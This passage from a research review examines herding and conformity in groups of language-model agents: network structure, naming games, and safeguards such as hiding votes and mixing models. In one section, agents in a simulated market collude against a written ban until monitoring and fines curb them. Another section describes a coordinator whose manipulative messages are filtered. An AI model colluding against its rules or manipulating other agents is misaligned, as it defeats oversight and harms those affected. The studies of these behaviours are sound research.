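| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| 1 | 84 | 82 | 86 |
| 2 | 84 | 83.6 | 84.4 |
| Final | 84 | 84 | 84 |

The unweighted average of the three initial estimates is 70%. Golub (2025) explains in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* that agents gain influence when others listen to them, and gain more if those listeners are influential too.

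If the three estimates have independent errors of the same typical size, averaging them equally is worth three observers. With these weights, the group is worth only 1/(0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 1.5. Adding more agents barely helps. If a thousand agents behave like B and share A's remaining 0.2 between them, A still has 80% of the weight, and the group is worth less than 1.6 observers.

Golub and Jackson proved a general version of this, as Bikhchandani and colleagues summarise. When agents weight all their neighbours equally, the final opinion of a large enough group comes arbitrarily close to the truth, as long as no agent has too many neighbours. This fails when one agent, or a small set of agents, has a share of the influence that doesn't shrink as the group grows.

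An influential agent isn't always harmful. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 are the best possible if A's typical error is about a third the size of the others'. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (2019) cites theory and experiments in which social influence made a crowd wiser, and other work in which excessively influential agents stopped a crowd from learning.

The theorem also assumes that the first estimates are right on average. Copies of one model that share a bias will agree on the biased number, whatever network connects them. Another assumption is that every agent keeps revising its estimate. According to *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017), the number of links doesn't affect what large groups learn by repeated averaging, but it can matter a great deal when agents choose one after another, because early agents then keep too much influence.

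### Why fewer links might help

Suppose Birch is the better library, but its advantage only shows after weeks of use. If ten agents can all read one another, they all see an early lead for Alder at once, and none of them may use Birch long enough to discover its advantage. If each agent reads only two neighbours, a few will probably still be using Birch when the advantage shows. A sparse network, one with few links per agent, can therefore preserve disagreement until the group finds the better option. This only works if agents give the evidence more weight than the number of neighbours on each side, because otherwise the Birch users just switch to Alder a little later.

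Limiting who can see whom also slows agreement. *Naming Games in Spatially-Embedded Random Networks* reports that the time a group of N simple programmed agents needs to agree on a word grows in proportion to √N if anyone can meet anyone, and to N if the agents sit on a grid and meet only those next to them. A group 100 times larger therefore takes about 10 times as long if anyone can meet anyone, and 100 times as long on the grid. A "small-world" network, which adds some long-distance links to mostly local ones, avoids nearly all of this slowdown. Its agreement time grows as N^0.4, so a group 100 times larger takes about six times as long.

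Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, measured how much having fixed neighbours slows agreement among language models. They placed 1,000 to 100,000 of the simulated agents from Flint and colleagues' naming game on networks. With 10,000 QwQ agents and four fixed neighbours each, agreement took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as in an open group, depending on the words. With 16 neighbours it never took more than 1.8 times as long, and with 256 the difference nearly vanished.

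Neither word in the naming game is better than the other, so testing whether the extra time is useful requires a task with right answers.

### One hub or many neighbours

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* reports such a test. Groups of seven agents judged whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true or false. In the central arrangements, information moved in one direction and a single agent gave the group's verdict after one round. That agent was either the hub of a star, which read six reports, or the top of a three-level hierarchy. In the distributed arrangements, each agent had two to six neighbours, and the group continued until it was unanimous or had completed ten rounds.

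Each agent stated a verdict y (1 for false, 0 for true), a confidence p between 0 and 1, and a short reason. The experimenters then calculated its new position with a formula:

s = [αpy + (1 − α)Σpⱼyⱼ] / [αp + (1 − α)Σpⱼ]

The sums run over the agent's neighbours, and α sets how much weight the agent gives itself. The agent's verdict becomes "false" if s is at least 0.5. Accuracy was usually highest at α = 0.75, and the next table shows the percentage accuracy at that setting.

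| Arrangement | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 64 | 70 | 67 |
| Star | 80 | 82 | 80 |
| Hierarchy | 75 | 78 | 79 |
| Ring, two neighbours each | 75 | 79 | 78 |
| Everyone linked, six neighbours each | 78 | 85 | 83 |

Every arrangement beat a single agent, and the star did about as well as the fully linked group. The experimenters report only that the standard errors were below 9 points, so gaps of two or three points are weak evidence of a real difference.

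Sparse networks had no advantage here. The fully linked groups were more accurate than the rings and reached unanimity in 3 to 4 rounds instead of 5 to 6. They also did better when the experimenters dropped the formula and let the agents respond to the text alone, with about 75% accuracy compared with about 70% for stars and rings. But fact-checking a claim may be a poor test of the argument for sparse networks, because the agents couldn't gather new evidence while they disagreed.

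Groups of GPT-4o agents made more high-confidence errors when each agent had more neighbours and gave itself less weight. Densely linked groups are wrong less often on average, but when they are wrong, all seven agents tend to give the wrong answer confidently. A group linked in a ring is more likely to still be divided, which would at least warn the person reading the result. The confidence scores came from the agents themselves, and nobody checked that they were well calibrated.

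The formula makes the effect of α hard to interpret. It adds the neighbours' weights instead of averaging them, so at α = 0.75 an agent on a ring keeps its verdict even when both of its neighbours disagree with equal confidence, while an agent with six equally confident neighbours switches once five of them disagree. At α = 1 the neighbours have no weight in the formula. The paper calls these agents "fully independent", yet their groups became unanimous faster than at any other setting. The agents still read their neighbours' reports before stating a verdict, so the conformity must have come from the reading.

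The hub's own model seemed to matter. When half of the other agents ran on GPT-4o and half on GPT-3.5, a GPT-4o hub was right 82% of the time and a GPT-3.5 hub 77%. Since the mix of other agents was the same, any real difference comes from the hub, though five points is a small gap given the standard errors. The experimenters also found that hubs agreed more with agents running on their own model. The GPT-4o hub, for example, agreed with GPT-4o agents 87% of the time and with GPT-3.5 agents 74%. They suggest that a hub is more receptive to reasoning like its own, but copies of one model would agree more often even if the hub hadn't read the reports. Recording the hub's verdict before it saw the reports would separate the two explanations.

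### Clusters that keep their own conventions

Networks can connect agents differently even when every agent has the same number of neighbours. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) tested eight networks of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, in which each agent had three neighbours. The agents played the naming game with ten letters and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. Each combination of network and memory length had 18 runs of 1,600 encounters, for a total of 432 runs.

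Four of the networks had short paths between any two agents and little clustering. The other four had longer paths, and most contained tight clusters joined by a few bridges. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call these four "centralized", but they have no hub like the one in the star, so "clustered" is a clearer name.

| | Open networks, memory 2 | Open networks, memory 10 | Clustered networks, memory 2 | Clustered networks, memory 10 |
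|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters until the group settled | 419 | 615 | 926 | 190 |
| Final encounters in which the letters matched | 99.6% | 85.2% | 94.2% | 89.1% |

With longer memories, open networks took longer to settle and clustered networks settled faster. A network counted as settled once the number of letters in use stopped changing, even if its agents still used different letters. The clustered networks with long memories settled quickly because each cluster fixed on its own letter. Clustered networks kept more letters in use than open ones at every memory length, and both kept more in use when memories were longer.

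The agents' choices suggest why. They mostly picked the letter that their recent partners had used most, and were guided less by which letters had earned them points. If all of an agent's partners switch to a new letter, that letter fills a memory of two after two encounters, but takes six to become the majority in a memory of ten. In a tight cluster, a long memory fills up with the letter that the same few partners use, so the agent keeps picking it, while in an open network it fills up with conflicting letters from past encounters.

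In all eight networks, agents that bridged clusters matched their partners less often than other agents did. This is nearly unavoidable, since an agent whose neighbours use different letters can't match all of them.

An engineer who measured only how often pairs of agents agreed would miss the split in these groups. A system with two stable conventions can have a match rate of around 90%, because most encounters are within a cluster. The split can hurt or help, depending on the task. Two teams that use different file formats will have trouble when they eventually have to exchange files, but two teams that pursue different theories about a fault in the code may find the bug sooner than if they shared one theory.

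### When a minority has most of the contacts

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, varied how much agents mixed with those who disagreed with them. Their 100 agents debated the ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after its crew has replaced every part. The agents held opinions on a seven-point scale, from strongly disagreeing to strongly agreeing that it is the same ship. In each of 100 rounds, every agent heard a neighbour's argument. If it accepted the argument, its opinion moved one step closer to the neighbour's. If it rejected the argument, its opinion moved one step away, and if it ignored the argument, its opinion stayed the same.

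Half of the agents started by strongly agreeing with the statement and half by strongly disagreeing. Groups running on Llama 3.2 3B drifted towards agreeing with it, within about 20 rounds when the two camps were well mixed and more slowly when they were not. Groups running on Gemma 3 4B stayed almost exactly where they had started on every network. The Llama agents can't have been following a majority, because the groups started evenly split. The drift comes from the model, but the experiment used only one statement, so it is impossible to tell whether Llama agents favour this answer to the puzzle or the word "agree".

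Cau and colleagues next cut the agreeing side to 30 agents, and then to 10. When links joined only agents from opposite camps, Llama groups still moved towards agreement, even when 90 agents started out disagreeing and only 10 agreeing. The disagreeing majority persisted more as agents had more like-minded neighbours, and it remained dominant when agents were linked only to their own camp.

The network partly explains how a 10% minority's view spreads. If links join only agents from opposite camps, the 10 minority agents take part in every debate at the start. Each of the other 90 then hears only the minority view, which makes it the majority view among that agent's neighbors.

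This also helps to explain Gemma's behaviour in a further test, in which agents could see how their neighbours' opinions were distributed. Gemma groups now shifted their opinions, but from a 90 to 10 start the minority view spread widely only in the network where every disagreeing agent saw itself surrounded by agreement. Llama groups given the same information moved to agreement from that start in all but the fully separated network, so their own lean towards agreement accounted for some of the shift. Cau and colleagues used one network for each level of mixing, and the minority always held the agreeing view, so a disagreeing minority might do much worse.

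Passaro and colleagues measured the advantage of a good position more directly. Their most uneven network had 10,000 agents with 8.6 neighbours on average, but a few hubs had up to 100. After a group had settled on one word, some agents became committed to the other. The next table shows the share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention in at least half of the runs, as a median across models and word pairs.

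| Position of the committed agents | Share of the group needed |
|---|---|
| Most neighbours | 2.6% |
| Random | 16.0% |
| Fewest neighbours | 34.9% |

The three figures are closer when converted to shares of encounters. An agent's share is proportional to its number of neighbours, which averages 8.6 in this network. The best-connected agents have about 55 each, so 2.6% of the group fills roughly 0.026 × 55 / 8.6, or 17%, of the places in encounters. The least-connected have about four each, so 34.9% of the group fills about 16%. In this network, a minority therefore needed about a sixth of the places, wherever its members were placed.

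### Groups that keep having the same ideas

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss 20 topics in AI research. The groups held 50 separate discussions of each topic and wrote one proposal per discussion. Most of the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.

They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains:

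V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities between proposals, divided by the number of proposals. If the proposals split into two equal groups, identical within each group and completely different between groups, two eigenvalues equal ½ and the score is 2. When experts judged which of two sets was more diverse, the set they chose had the higher score 87% of the time.

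Groups of agents playing early-career researchers, with nobody senior, scored 8.08, compared with 4.65 for groups of experts from different fields. An AI judge rated the experts' proposals slightly better overall, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88, but rated the juniors' proposals the most workable.

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to authority, but their other results complicate this. Proposals from groups led by a senior expert clustered about as tightly as those from groups with no assigned roles, so adding a leader didn't obviously reduce variety. When everyone in a group had the same rank, agents playing senior researchers had more varied ideas than those playing juniors. Groups with a hierarchy of senior, mid-career and junior researchers kept much of the variety found in the all-junior groups. Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces variety only when combined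 with hierarchy, and the results from the mixed groups suggest that the hierarchy must be of a particular kind.

Larger groups scored only slightly higher. Chen and colleagues report that the score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven, so the scores themselves must have been about 3.1 and 3.3. Each group wrote a single proposal whatever its size, so there was no reason to expect the score to grow in proportion to the number of agents, and the falling ratio doesn't mean that larger groups did worse.

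Discussions preserved more variety when agents wrote down their ideas before reading anyone else's, because the discussion then began with a wider range. Working in subgroups also preserved more variety, because agents went on criticising one another for longer.

The low scores reflect similarity between separate discussions. Within a single discussion, ideas became more varied over the rounds while the general direction settled. Agents in different discussions never saw one another, so the 50 groups weren't herding with one another. More likely, discussion pulled each group towards the proposals its model treats as safest, and the groups arrived at similar places because they shared a model. Comparing these groups with the same agents writing alone would show how much of the similarity comes from discussion.

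### Network or model?

Chen and colleagues conclude that structure, more than the model, causes the loss of variety, but their comparisons between models make this doubtful as a general rule. Groups running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 produced a narrow range of ideas under every arrangement, although the arrangements ranked in the same order as with DeepSeek-V3. With o1-mini, subgroups seemed to reduce variety, but the agents' assigned roles also changed in that comparison.

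The naming-game simulations separate the model's influence from the network's more cleanly, because Passaro and colleagues ran the same simulated agents on every network. Of 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 favoured the same word on all the networks. The model therefore determined which word won in nearly every case, and the network mainly affected how long it took. In one of the two exceptions, groups of 100,000 GPT-4o agents always chose "she" over "he" when anyone could meet anyone, but always chose "he" when each agent had four fixed neighbours. Chance can't explain the reversal, since it became more consistent as the groups grew.

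A network could also produce agreement that did not occur without one. In the open arrangement, large Llama groups never agreed on "old" or "young", as Flint and colleagues had found. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, the groups always agreed. Agreement disappeared again when the simulation reshuffled the neighbours before every encounter, so it depended on the same agents meeting repeatedly. For "less" and "more", switching from the open arrangement to fixed neighbours made almost no difference.

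The influence of well-connected agents is the most dependable network effect. It appears in DeGroot's averaging, which involves no language model, and Passaro and colleagues found the same ranking of positions in every condition, apart from some ties. Other network effects change direction with the model. When committed agents were placed at random, the conventions of GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents were easier to overturn on sparse networks than in open groups. The words that Llama groups preferred were harder to overturn on sparse networks. Committed agents had to make up a median of 31% of the group on the sparsest network, compared with 24% in the open group. An engineer who tests a layout with one model therefore can't assume that it will be as stable with another.

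Mehdizadeh and Hilbert give some reason to expect their results to hold for other models. They showed 240 of their agents' decisions to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, which chose the same letter as Gemini about 95% of the time. But they didn't rerun the groups with those models, and matching on 95% of single decisions doesn't guarantee the same group outcome.

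## Which rules and safeguards reduce herding, and at what cost?

Designers can try to reduce herding by changing what agents see, the models they run on, their instructions, or the rules the system enforces. Most of these measures have a drawback, because agents that are harder to mislead are often harder to correct as well.

### Hiding votes

*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) directly tested the effect of hiding earlier votes. Agents running on GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok-4 answered graduate-level science questions and voted on which answer to adopt. The answer that got the first vote won 54.1% of the time when agents couldn't see earlier votes and 67.8% of the time when they could. By agent, the rate doubled for GPT-5, from 40% to 80%, and rose by 9 to 17 percentage points for the others.

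The 13.7-point difference is a good estimate of how much the agents followed the votes, since only the visibility of the votes changed. It doesn't show that the groups became less accurate, because the answer that got the first vote may often have been right.

Revealing the agents' identities caused a different problem by making one agent more dominant and decisions harder to reach. GPT-5 voted for its own answer 88.4% of the time when votes carried names, compared with 81.0% when they were anonymous. Its answer became the group's choice in 40.9% of tasks instead of 29.8%, and ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2%.

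Agents can still infer one another's opinions when the vote count is hidden. *The PIMMUR Principles* replaced the vote summary in Cho and colleagues' experiment with a round-table discussion, so the tested agent had to work out the others' opinions from what they said. Peer influence persisted, and the odds of an agent changing its opinion were 1.54 times as high under the experimental condition. If 20% of agents would have changed their opinion anyway, that ratio would raise the share to about 28%.

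A designer can also keep the counts but stop sorting by them. In Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment, nearly all the models herded less when the titles appeared in shuffled order.

The evidence for randomising who speaks first is mostly theoretical. *Position* (2026), a paper on how agents' interactions affect safety and fairness, reports that small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1%. The paper concludes that the first agent's decision passes unchanged through the group. But copies of a large model might agree this often even without seeing each other's answers, so the figures alone don't prove a cascade.

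If the first agent does decide the outcome, choosing the order at random stops the same agent from deciding every time. But it doesn't make any single decision safer. In the library example, where all the agents are equally accurate, the chance of a wrong cascade is 15.5% whichever agent goes first.

### Collecting private answers first

A group is less likely to get a single decision wrong if several agents answer before they see anyone else's choice. Suppose the first ten agents in the library example choose privately, the system then publishes their choices, and the rest choose in turn as before. The chance that the group settles on the wrong library falls from 15.5% to 6.3%. With twenty private choices, it falls to 2.2%.

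Choosing alone makes the first ten agents less accurate. Each is right 70% of the time, whereas the first ten agents in an open queue are right about 80% of the time on average. This is harmless if only the group's final decision matters, but if every agent acts on its own choice straight away, the first ten make more mistakes in order to improve later agents' choices.

The available tests on agents suggest the same. In Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' experiment, voters were more accurate right after writing their own assessments than after reading everyone's. Chen and colleagues' groups kept more varied ideas when members wrote before reading.

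Private answers can also use fewer resources than discussion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that deliberation used up to 2.5 times the resources of its baseline and gave worse results. Even on the questions where the models disagreed most, the baseline scored 71.3% and one deliberation method scored 15.1%. The study covered question answering and left out the strongest models of the time, so it may understate how much discussion can help better models or longer tasks.

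On some tasks, isolating agents prevents useful cooperation. Anthropic compared two ways of searching 15 open-source projects for security flaws with its Claude Mythos Preview model. Independent agents, each assigned a place to look, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. About half of the group's flaws were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents. Within those directories, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so running both would find more than using all the tokens on either one.

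### Breaking a silence

A group that has already conformed may need someone to say that others have doubts too. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) studied pluralistic ignorance, in which group members publicly go along with a norm that many of them privately reject. In each scenario, one agent either voiced its own concerns, claimed to have spoken privately with several others who shared them, or claimed that 80% had opposed the norm in an anonymous poll. The table shows how often these statements set off a cascade of open dissent.

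| What the dissenter said | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 70B | Kimi-K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have concerns" | 14% | 48% | 9% | 0% |
| Several others agree privately | 10% | 64% | 47% | 0% |
| 80% opposed it in a poll | 8% | 25% | 36% | 0% |

Each figure covers 100 scenarios. The fall from 64% to 25% for GPT-4o is too large to be chance, but the fall from 47% to 36% for Llama could be. The paper's explanation is that agents respond more to social signals than to statistics. They may also have had less reason to believe a poll that a lone dissenter claimed to have run. Collecting private votes and publishing the real result would test disclosure better. Kimi-K2.7 agents didn't respond to any of the three messages, so the measure may have no effect on some models.

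### Mixing models

Having agents answer privately doesn't create variety if they would all give the same answer anyway. In one of Anthropic's tests, 30 agents running on the same model started working on a game at the same time, and 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. The obvious remedy is to run the agents on different models.

Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, tested the effect of mixing models on simulated policy decisions. Three agents argued for one policy each over three rounds. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate, and each ranked the policies according to a value such as security or simplicity. They did not see one another's rankings. In one version, every agent ran on the same Mistral model. In the other, each evaluator ran on a different model with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and the three debaters used models from the same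 pool.

The main measure was how concentrated the evaluators' first choices were. If v is the number of first choices that the most popular policy received, then

concentration = (v − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

This gives 100% if all seven agree and 14.3% if the largest group has three members, the fewest possible with seven evaluators and three policies.

| Scenario | One model | Seven models | Seven models, weighted |
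|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% | 40.8% |
| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% | 26.6% |

A concentration of 70.9% means about 5.6 of the seven evaluators agreed on average, and 46.1% means about 4.5 did. In the housing scenario, the largest group shrank from about 4.5 to 3.4, close to the minimum of three.

The effect on decisions depended on the scenario. In the child welfare scenario, one option, a well-staffed programme to keep families together, was more attractive than the others. It won all 25 runs with one model and 32 of 35 with seven models, so mixing models added minority opinions but rarely changed the result. In the housing scenario, the options were rent control, fewer building restrictions and public housing. Public housing won 23 of 25 runs with one model but only 12 of 35 with seven, while rent control won 15. The wider split is useful for showing that the question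 is contested, but a city that ran the system once would get a less predictable recommendation.

The last column of the table shows the results of Sela's second intervention, which gave more weight to the rankings of evaluators whose reasoning better reflected their assigned value. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the reasoning. Concentration fell further in the child welfare scenario, because several evaluators in the majority had low scores. It rose slightly in the housing scenario, because the two highest-scoring perspectives both favoured fewer building restrictions. Weighting votes by these scores can therefore reduce diversity if the highest-scoring evaluators agree.

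Sela's experiment shows that mixing different models can reduce a shared bias, but it doesn't show that mixing reduces herding, because the evaluators never saw each other's choices. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Sela compared the mixture with only one single-model group, and another model might have been less uniform than Mistral. Sela also matched each model to the role whose typical vocabulary it used most, which may have made the mixed group more varied than random assignment would.

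In an earlier design, Sela showed the evaluators one another's critiques. They often switched to a policy that nobody had criticised, and agreement increased. Showing each evaluator only one relevant counter-argument still destabilised the small models, which tended either to keep their position entirely or to give it up. When Sela instead asked evaluators to reread their own reasoning, none changed its vote in ten test runs.

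*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) also found limited benefits from mixing models when it measured how many facts agents retained while discussing news stories. A group combining three generations of GPT models and another combining GPT, Gemini and Qwen models both lost facts from round to round, although mixing slowed the loss. Giving agents more stubborn or more receptive personas could keep their positions apart, but it had only small and inconsistent effects on how many facts they retained. Agents can therefore continue to disagree while using less and less of the evidence.

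### Telling agents to resist

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the prompt telling agents not to follow the crowd. Hussain and Nielbo measured the drawbacks of such instructions in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. They define resistance as the share of correct answers an agent keeps when its peers unanimously give a wrong one, and receptivity as the share of wrong answers it corrects when its peers unanimously give the right one. Without any such instruction, the 23 models they tested averaged 74.9% resistance and 59.6% receptivity on the MMLU exam questions.

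An invented example shows why both numbers matter. Suppose an agent disagrees with its unanimous peers on 100 questions, and either the agent or the peers are right on each. The agent keeps 75% of its correct answers and accepts 60% of its peers' corrections. Adding an instruction to stand firm raises the first figure to 83% and lowers the second to 45%.

| Questions on which the peers are right | Agent's final score without the instruction | Agent's final score with the instruction |
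|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 72 | 75.4 |
| 50 of 100 | 67.5 | 64 |
| 80 of 100 | 63 | 52.6 |

The instruction gains 8 points on questions where the peers are wrong and loses 15 where they are right. It therefore helps overall only if the peers are right in fewer than about 35% of the disagreements (8/(8 + 15)).

The same calculation works for the methods that Hussain and Nielbo tested. The next table gives the change in percentage points on MMLU.

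| Method | Resistance | Receptivity | Helps if peers are right in fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | 29% of disagreements |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | 47% |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | 32% |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | 34% |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | 31% |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 | any share |

Telling agents to resist the majority will usually make a group of honest peers less accurate. If five agents are each right 70% of the time on a two-option question, and their errors are independent, four who agree against one are right about 93% of the time. The instruction makes more sense where some peers may be adversaries, or where they have probably all copied the same source.

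Hussain and Nielbo designed Anchored Reconsideration to avoid this trade-off. It tells the agent to judge the question on its merits and to change its answer only if it can name a reason. The instruction still reduced receptivity more than it increased resistance. Hussain and Nielbo argue that an agent can't be selective without information that distinguishes a confident wrong peer from a confident right one, and that no prompt wording supplies it.

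In the experiment with dissenters, one dissenter with the correct answer in an otherwise wrong group lowered conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU. The Devil's Advocate method instead added a dissenter with a different wrong answer, and the small gain in resistance could have been due to chance. Assigning an agent to disagree therefore does not replace having one that knows the correct answer.

Asking agents to reason before answering was the only method that could improve both resistance and receptivity. On MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On subjects that rely on recall, it made no reliable difference. On the harder GPQA science questions, which the models seldom solved, it raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10. Hussain and Nielbo divided the MMLU subjects into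 these two groups after seeing the overall pattern, which weakens the result a little, though an independent rater who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

They suggest that designers have agents work out an answer before seeing their peers' answers, or give them a tool that can check it. They tested neither safeguard. In their experiment, the peers' answers were already in the prompt when the agent began to reason.

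Anthropic similarly concluded from two tests that making agents more sceptical would help against a source that sometimes lies, but would make it harder for a lone agent with the decisive fact to persuade the others. In the first test, agents relied too much on such a source. In the second, each group of four agents had enough facts between them to make the right choice, but the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running on other Claude models in only 17 to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

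### Telling agents how to organise

Instructions about teamwork had little effect in another of Anthropic's experiments. Groups of 10 to 80 coding agents, sharing a forum and a code repository, spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The games were bad whether the prompt only told the agents to form teams, prescribed teams with particular roles, such as programming or artistic direction, or put one agent in charge as chief executive.

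The model mattered more than the organisation chart. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left most of their proposed changes unmerged. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files extensively and merged their work. These figures don't measure herding, but they suggest that giving agents an organisation chart is a weak way to change how they work together.

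### Enforcing a rule

Agents can ignore an instruction without consequences, but not an enforced rule. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a simulated market with two firms and two products. Each firm was an agent that decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit and couldn't message each other, but they could still collude by specialising in different products.

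The experiment had three versions, with 90 runs each. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, the prompt banned collusion and market division. In the third, software monitored the firms' public output and imposed penalties, first a warning and then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits. A firm that persisted could be suspended from the market. The agents could see their status and how to return to good standing.

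| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion level (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference to collusion overall. It reduced collusion between Grok-4 Fast agents, but collusion between GPT-5 Mini agents was higher with the ban. Sanctions reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. Pairs using different companies' models colluded about as much as pairs using the same model, so mixing models did not protect against collusion here.

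The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Profits were about 16% lower than with no rules, partly because firms paid fines and partly because they competed more, which was the purpose of the rules.

This experiment measures collusion, not herding. The firms colluded by becoming different from each other, and the sanctions pushed both to make a similar mix of products. A rule's success here is therefore not direct evidence that it would stop agents from copying one another.

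What one may infer is narrower. When a written instruction conflicts with an agent's goal, it may have little effect, while a penalty can change what the agent finds worthwhile. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express this as

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that evidence of collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from that sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra 300 a round and the chance of a sanction is one half, the expected loss must be at least 600.

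Even this inference needs caution, because the experiment changed several things at once. The agents under sanctions also received a status report every round that advised them to diversify, and the paper gives no separate result for the report without the fines. The software also penalised specialisation and market concentration, the same quantities that define the collusion level, so agents that learned to avoid these penalties would automatically have a low collusion level.

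Requiring agents to give their first answers privately is simpler to enforce than fining them for herding, because it needs no judgement about motives. To impose fines, a monitor would need to know what each agent would have chosen on its own as well as what it chose publicly. An agent that follows others may also be making the best choice available to it.

### Filtering what a central agent sends out

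de Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate (2026), in *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed the safeguard between a coordinator and the agents it tried to influence. Thirty agents on a network repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours, and a coordinator sent some of them messages encouraging cooperation. In the governed version, a filter rejected messages that used fear, false or exaggerated claims, or very intense language. In the unconstrained version, the system could choose any message, including manipulative ones that the experimenters had added to the pool.

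Cooperation was 30.0% in governed groups, which had the filter, and 27.7% in unconstrained groups, which did not. This difference was not statistically significant across five repetitions with different random starts. On the paper's main measure, governed groups scored 0.176 and unconstrained groups scored zero. That measure multiplies cooperation, autonomy, fairness and "integrity", and integrity is zero whenever the chosen message is misleading, so the unconstrained groups would have scored zero whatever the agents did.

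The filter takes less than a millionth of a second per decision because it reads labels that already mark each message as factual or misleading. Real messages don't come with reliable labels, and checking their claims would take much longer.

The experiment also does not measure herding. The agents imitated their neighbours to some extent, but a fixed formula produced that imitation, and the language model only judged how persuasive each message was. The result supports checking an influential agent's broadcasts before they reach everyone else, but it does not show how much this would reduce copying.

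### When agents narrow without peers

The most discouraging evidence comes from long conversations. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or outside information. The agents kept using new words but expressed a narrow range of meanings. Human discussions on Reddit, matched by topic and length, covered a wider range.

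Kong and colleagues measured this with embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. They then tried thirteen interventions, including different prompts and personas, mixed models, larger groups, changes to the agents' memory, random text inserted every 30 rounds, and training that rewarded diverse output. None reliably restored a broad and coherent range of ideas.

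Some interventions failed. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in word choice, from 0 to 2 gave Phi-4 agents a vocabulary about 36 times as large, but the distance their conversations moved from their starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training for diversity made separate conversations less alike, but only because each one degenerated into different nonsense. In another test, altering a model's internal activity to make it less likely to agree cut its bias towards compliance by 58% but didn't stop the narrowing.

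A single model reading its own output levelled off in a similar way, so the narrowing may not require peers. Kong and colleagues suspect the narrowing comes from text generation itself. A model continues the text in its context, and patterns already common there become more likely to appear again. Their analysis of a small Llama model found internal components that retrieved and repeated earlier sequences, which fits this explanation, but they call it only a candidate mechanism.

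The result deserves weight because it covers ten models, including some from 2026, and many kinds of fix. It is weaker evidence that no fix can work, because most conditions had only three runs per model and the experiment could have missed moderate improvements. Inserting random text is also very different from giving agents a test result or a new document relevant to their task. Preventing agents from seeing one another's messages would probably not stop this kind of narrowing.

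### Which measures have faced a direct test?

Few of the measures against herding have been tested directly, that is, by comparing how much agents follow one another with and without the measure.

| Measure | Evidence on herding | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hide vote counts | Direct, in groups of agents | Agents lose information when early votes are right |
| Shuffle a list instead of ranking it | Direct, in populations of agents and people | Herding on visible counts remains |
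| Collect private answers first | Direct for when agents vote; the effect on cascades is theoretical | Early agents can't learn from others |
| Randomise who speaks first | Theory only | Doesn't make a single decision safer |
| Reveal private dissent | Direct, but only for breaking existing conformity | Has no effect on some models |
| Mix different models | By analogy, from shared bias and collusion | Decisions can become less predictable |
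| Instruct agents to resist | Direct for one agent facing scripted peers | Agents also reject correct peers |
| Make agents reason first | Direct for one agent facing scripted peers | Helps reliably only where the agent can work out the answer |
| Prescribe roles or a leader | By analogy, from coding projects | Little effect on the work |
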